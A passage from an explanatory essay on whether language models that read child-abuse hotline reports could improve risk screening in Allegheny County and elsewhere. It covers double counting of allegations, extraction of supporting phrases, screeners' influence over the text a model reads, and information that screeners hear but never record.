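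The greater danger is probably double counting, which Allegheny's allegation flags already make possible. If a father in a custody dispute reports that the mother is using heroin, a model that uses the report as input might raise her score from 4 to 14, and a screener who half believes him could treat the higher score as independent support for his claim.

An agency could reduce this risk by showing two scores, one from the records alone and one that includes the report. The screener could then see that the father's allegation accounted for the whole difference. The agency could also use the language model to find relevant passages and leave the score alone. Perron and colleagues had their model supply the phrases behind each classification, and the reviewer judged about nine in ten of the phrases valid. About 7 percent were not exact quotations, so a screener would still need to check the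 phrases against the report, though that is much easier than checking a score.

### What the screener would still know

A model that reads reports would still depend on the screener to ask the right questions, such as who looks after the baby in Daniel's home in the mornings. A language model might suggest questions during the call, but a nervous caller may tell a sympathetic person more than they would say in response to a checklist.

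The screener also writes the text that the model uses. If she is already worried, she may write a longer and more alarming report, and the score she gets back would partly reflect her own opinion. She might also do this deliberately. Moon and colleagues cite earlier research in which caseworkers adjusted an algorithm's inputs to get foster parents more money. Allegheny's screeners already think about how the allegation flags will affect the score, and free text would give them far more ways to influence it.

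It is less clear whether the screener or the model is better placed to judge a caller's credibility. The screener hears hesitation, anger or rehearsed phrases, and she can ask how the caller knows. A written report may preserve very little of this. But a model could learn from thousands of past reports which kinds of caller tend to be right, while a screener seldom finds out whether a caller was right. The model's accuracy would depend on the quality of the outcomes it learned from. If investigators tend to believe police officers and doubt young children, a model trained on their findings will do the same.

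A screener may leave other facts out of the record because she thinks they're trivial, is short of time, or is restricted by law in what she can record. She may still take them into account, perhaps without being able to say how.

How much of the screener's information the model lacks depends on how a county divides the work. In Allegheny, the screener has usually questioned the caller directly. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, a hotline worker records the allegation and the screening team takes its key details from that record, so most of what the team knows about the call is already in writing. A model that could read the record would have nearly the same information as the team. In Allegheny, it would still lack whatever the screener heard but didn't write down.
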